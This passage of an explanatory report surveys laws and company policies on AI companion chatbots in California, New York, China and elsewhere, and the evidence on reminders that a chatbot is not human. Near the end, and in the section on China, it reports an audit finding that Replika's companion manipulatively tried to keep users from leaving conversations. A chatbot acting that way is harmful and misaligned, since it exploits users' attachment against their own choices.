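California has also adopted one outright ban. DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site, reports a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16.

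### New York

New York already had a law covering users of all ages. According to the New York State Senate, it requires companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services and to remind all users, at least once a day and during chats of more than three hours, that they aren't talking to a human.

On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a law that forbids chatbots to simulate a relationship with anyone under 18. It is much tougher than California's law, which tries to stop chatbots from exploiting a relationship with a child. Hochul said that minors would no longer have access to chatbots "that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

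Two of its bans could backfire. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists them among the prohibited features:

- Chatbots may not ask minors unprompted questions about their emotions. If a boy asks for help with an essay and mentions that he hasn't slept for three days, a cautious company might stop its chatbot from asking whether he is all right.
- Chatbots may not use personal or health information that a minor shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Suppose a girl says on Monday that she wants to die, and on Wednesday asks how many painkillers are in a packet. A chatbot that can't use Monday's conversation may treat this as an ordinary question.

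Fox Rothschild's summary mentions no exception for safety. California also turns off long-term memory for children by default, but exempts information that a company needs to keep the child safe.

Critics also think the law is too vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). If a girl shows a chatbot her poem and it calls the last line lovely, is that flattery? In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version of the bill, which regulated "advanced chatbots", would cover homework tutors and accessibility apps. The final version refers to "AI companions", but Fox Rothschild describes these as systems that give ongoing, adaptive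 responses, a description that would still fit many ordinary chatbots.

### China

China does more than either state to discourage reliance among adults. Its rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Companies may not pander to users to the point of making them emotionally dependent and harming their real relationships, and may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. Minors can't have virtual partners or relatives, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

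Latham & Watkins, a law firm, lists the two-hour reminders among the steps for users who show signs of dependence. But the full text of the rules, translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), applies them to anyone who uses a service continuously for two hours. Users who seem dependent must also see a prominent notice that AI is producing the replies.

Several of the rules address complaints made about companion apps elsewhere. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation, which would forbid the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Users can copy or delete their chats, and companies may not share them without the user's explicit consent unless another law allows it. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which a big company could easily afford, but regulators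 can also order a service to shut down.

The same rules that protect users also impose political control. They ban content that violates "socialist core values" and require companies to collect users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. That contact could save a suicidal user's life, but people who want to confide a secret may hesitate to register.

Two Chinese legal scholars, 董 and 汪 (2026), argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the rules define vulnerable people too narrowly and should also consider their mental condition. This would direct help to a 35-year-old with psychosis, whom age-based rules overlook. But a company would have to assess users' mental health from their conversations, which is intrusive and easy to get wrong.

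### Therapy bans, Congress and other countries

By July 2026, 12 American states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse. Illinois took a different approach in August 2025 by banning companies from offering therapy by AI, though licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as paperwork. The ban doesn't stop anyone from confiding in ChatGPT. The ban could therefore block a product that researchers have tested as a treatment, such as Therabot, while leaving companion apps that make no medical claims available.

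Congress is divided over children's online safety. The House passed a package on the issue in June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, partly about AI chatbots, and several senators have called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Another Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, directly addresses concern about children who rely on chatbots for emotional support (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

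The European Union's AI Act bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. It also requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI unless this is obvious. Australia's online safety codes focus on keeping sexual and self-harm material away from children. Neither the EU nor Australia tries to stop adults from becoming attached to a chatbot that complies with these rules.

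### Do reminders help?

Lawmakers like reminders that a chatbot isn't human because the reminders are cheap and restrict nobody. A reminder could help someone who is confused about this, such as a young child or a person with dementia. It might also interrupt a growing delusion.

Most attached users already know that their companion isn't human, however. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in February 2026 that compulsory reminders may be ineffective or even harmful. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius says it would be a mistake to expect reminders to do much to protect people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". Reminders could also add to the distress of people who are already isolated. Arthur would learn nothing new from a nightly notice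 that Rose isn't human, but it would remind him that he has no human company.

The two researchers also worry that people may confide more in something they know is artificial, without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer (WUWM (2026)). *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan (2025)) describes an experiment with the opposite result, in which participants who believed that a chatbot was human disclosed more and felt better supported. But these participants were misled about what they were talking to, and someone who has known for a year that her boyfriend is software may react quite differently to a notice saying so. The forum member who regularly asked Wren about its code found that this openness made their feelings stronger.

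None of this is direct evidence on the reminders that laws require. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo make an argument without testing it in a trial, and they want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best, according to Michigan State University (2026). California, New York and China have therefore all required reminders without good evidence that they reduce dependence.

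Prompts to take a break are meant to help people notice how long they have been talking, not to correct a mistake about what the chatbot is. A prompt at one in the morning might get a teenager to go to bed, but the same prompt could feel like a dismissal to someone who is confiding suicidal thoughts.

The time thresholds also miss a lot of heavy use. If Maya chats from seven until half past nine, she gets one reminder under China's rule and none under a three-hour rule. If she opens the app ten times a day for 20 minutes each time, she spends more than three hours on it and may never see a reminder.

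Researchers could compare the options in a trial that randomly assigns new users to receive no reminders, notices that the chatbot is AI, prompts to take a break, or suggestions to contact a friend. After six months, they could measure loneliness, contact with other people and how hard users would find it to stop using the chatbot. They would need enough isolated users to analyse them separately, because a reminder that helps other users could hurt isolated ones and still look harmless on average.

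### What companies tell their chatbots to do

OpenAI accepts emotional conversations but discourages unhealthy dependence. In October 2025 it introduced a test of whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's policies on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT" (OpenAI). On this test, the August version of its default model gave acceptable replies 50.7% of the time and the October version 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

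That is a large improvement on the test, but the scores don't represent ordinary conversations, so they don't mean that half of ChatGPT's replies used to encourage dependence. OpenAI also wrote the policy and used language models to grade the replies. The test shows that the chatbot follows OpenAI's rules much better than before, but not whether users have become less dependent.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that experts found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. This supports OpenAI's decision to move people in crisis off GPT-4o, the model that the #keep4o protesters wanted back, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o was bad for everyone who was fond of it.

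OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, or about 1.2 million of the more than 800 million weekly users it had at the time (Platformer). Elon's survey suggested a much higher rate of attachment, but OpenAI looked for signs of a potential problem in one week of use, and many people who would miss ChatGPT never say so in their chats.

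Similarly, under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may give emotional support, but should also care whether the person has other people to turn to, and shouldn't encourage reliance that the person wouldn't endorse on reflection. This standard could lead to different conclusions about Arthur and Maya, because he might endorse his evenings with Rose while she might regret hers. But a chatbot can't easily judge what a user would think on reflection, especially if the user has told it only one side of the story.

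Replika's maker says its companion encourages users to take breaks, but an audit by De Freitas and colleagues found that it often tried to stop them from leaving. A company's stated policy is therefore weak evidence of how its chatbot behaves, and outside audits like those in SB 1119 could help check that behavior.

### What psychologists advise

In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned people not to use general-purpose chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for care from a qualified professional. It also urged developers to prevent unhealthy dependence. The advice does not rule out using a chatbot alongside therapy, as many people already do.

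Advice not to replace a therapist with ChatGPT is less useful to someone who can't get therapy. It doesn't help a man on a four-month waiting list, because he has no therapist to replace. More practical advice would be to keep his place on the list, tell at least one person how he is feeling, and decide now whom he will call if he gets worse.
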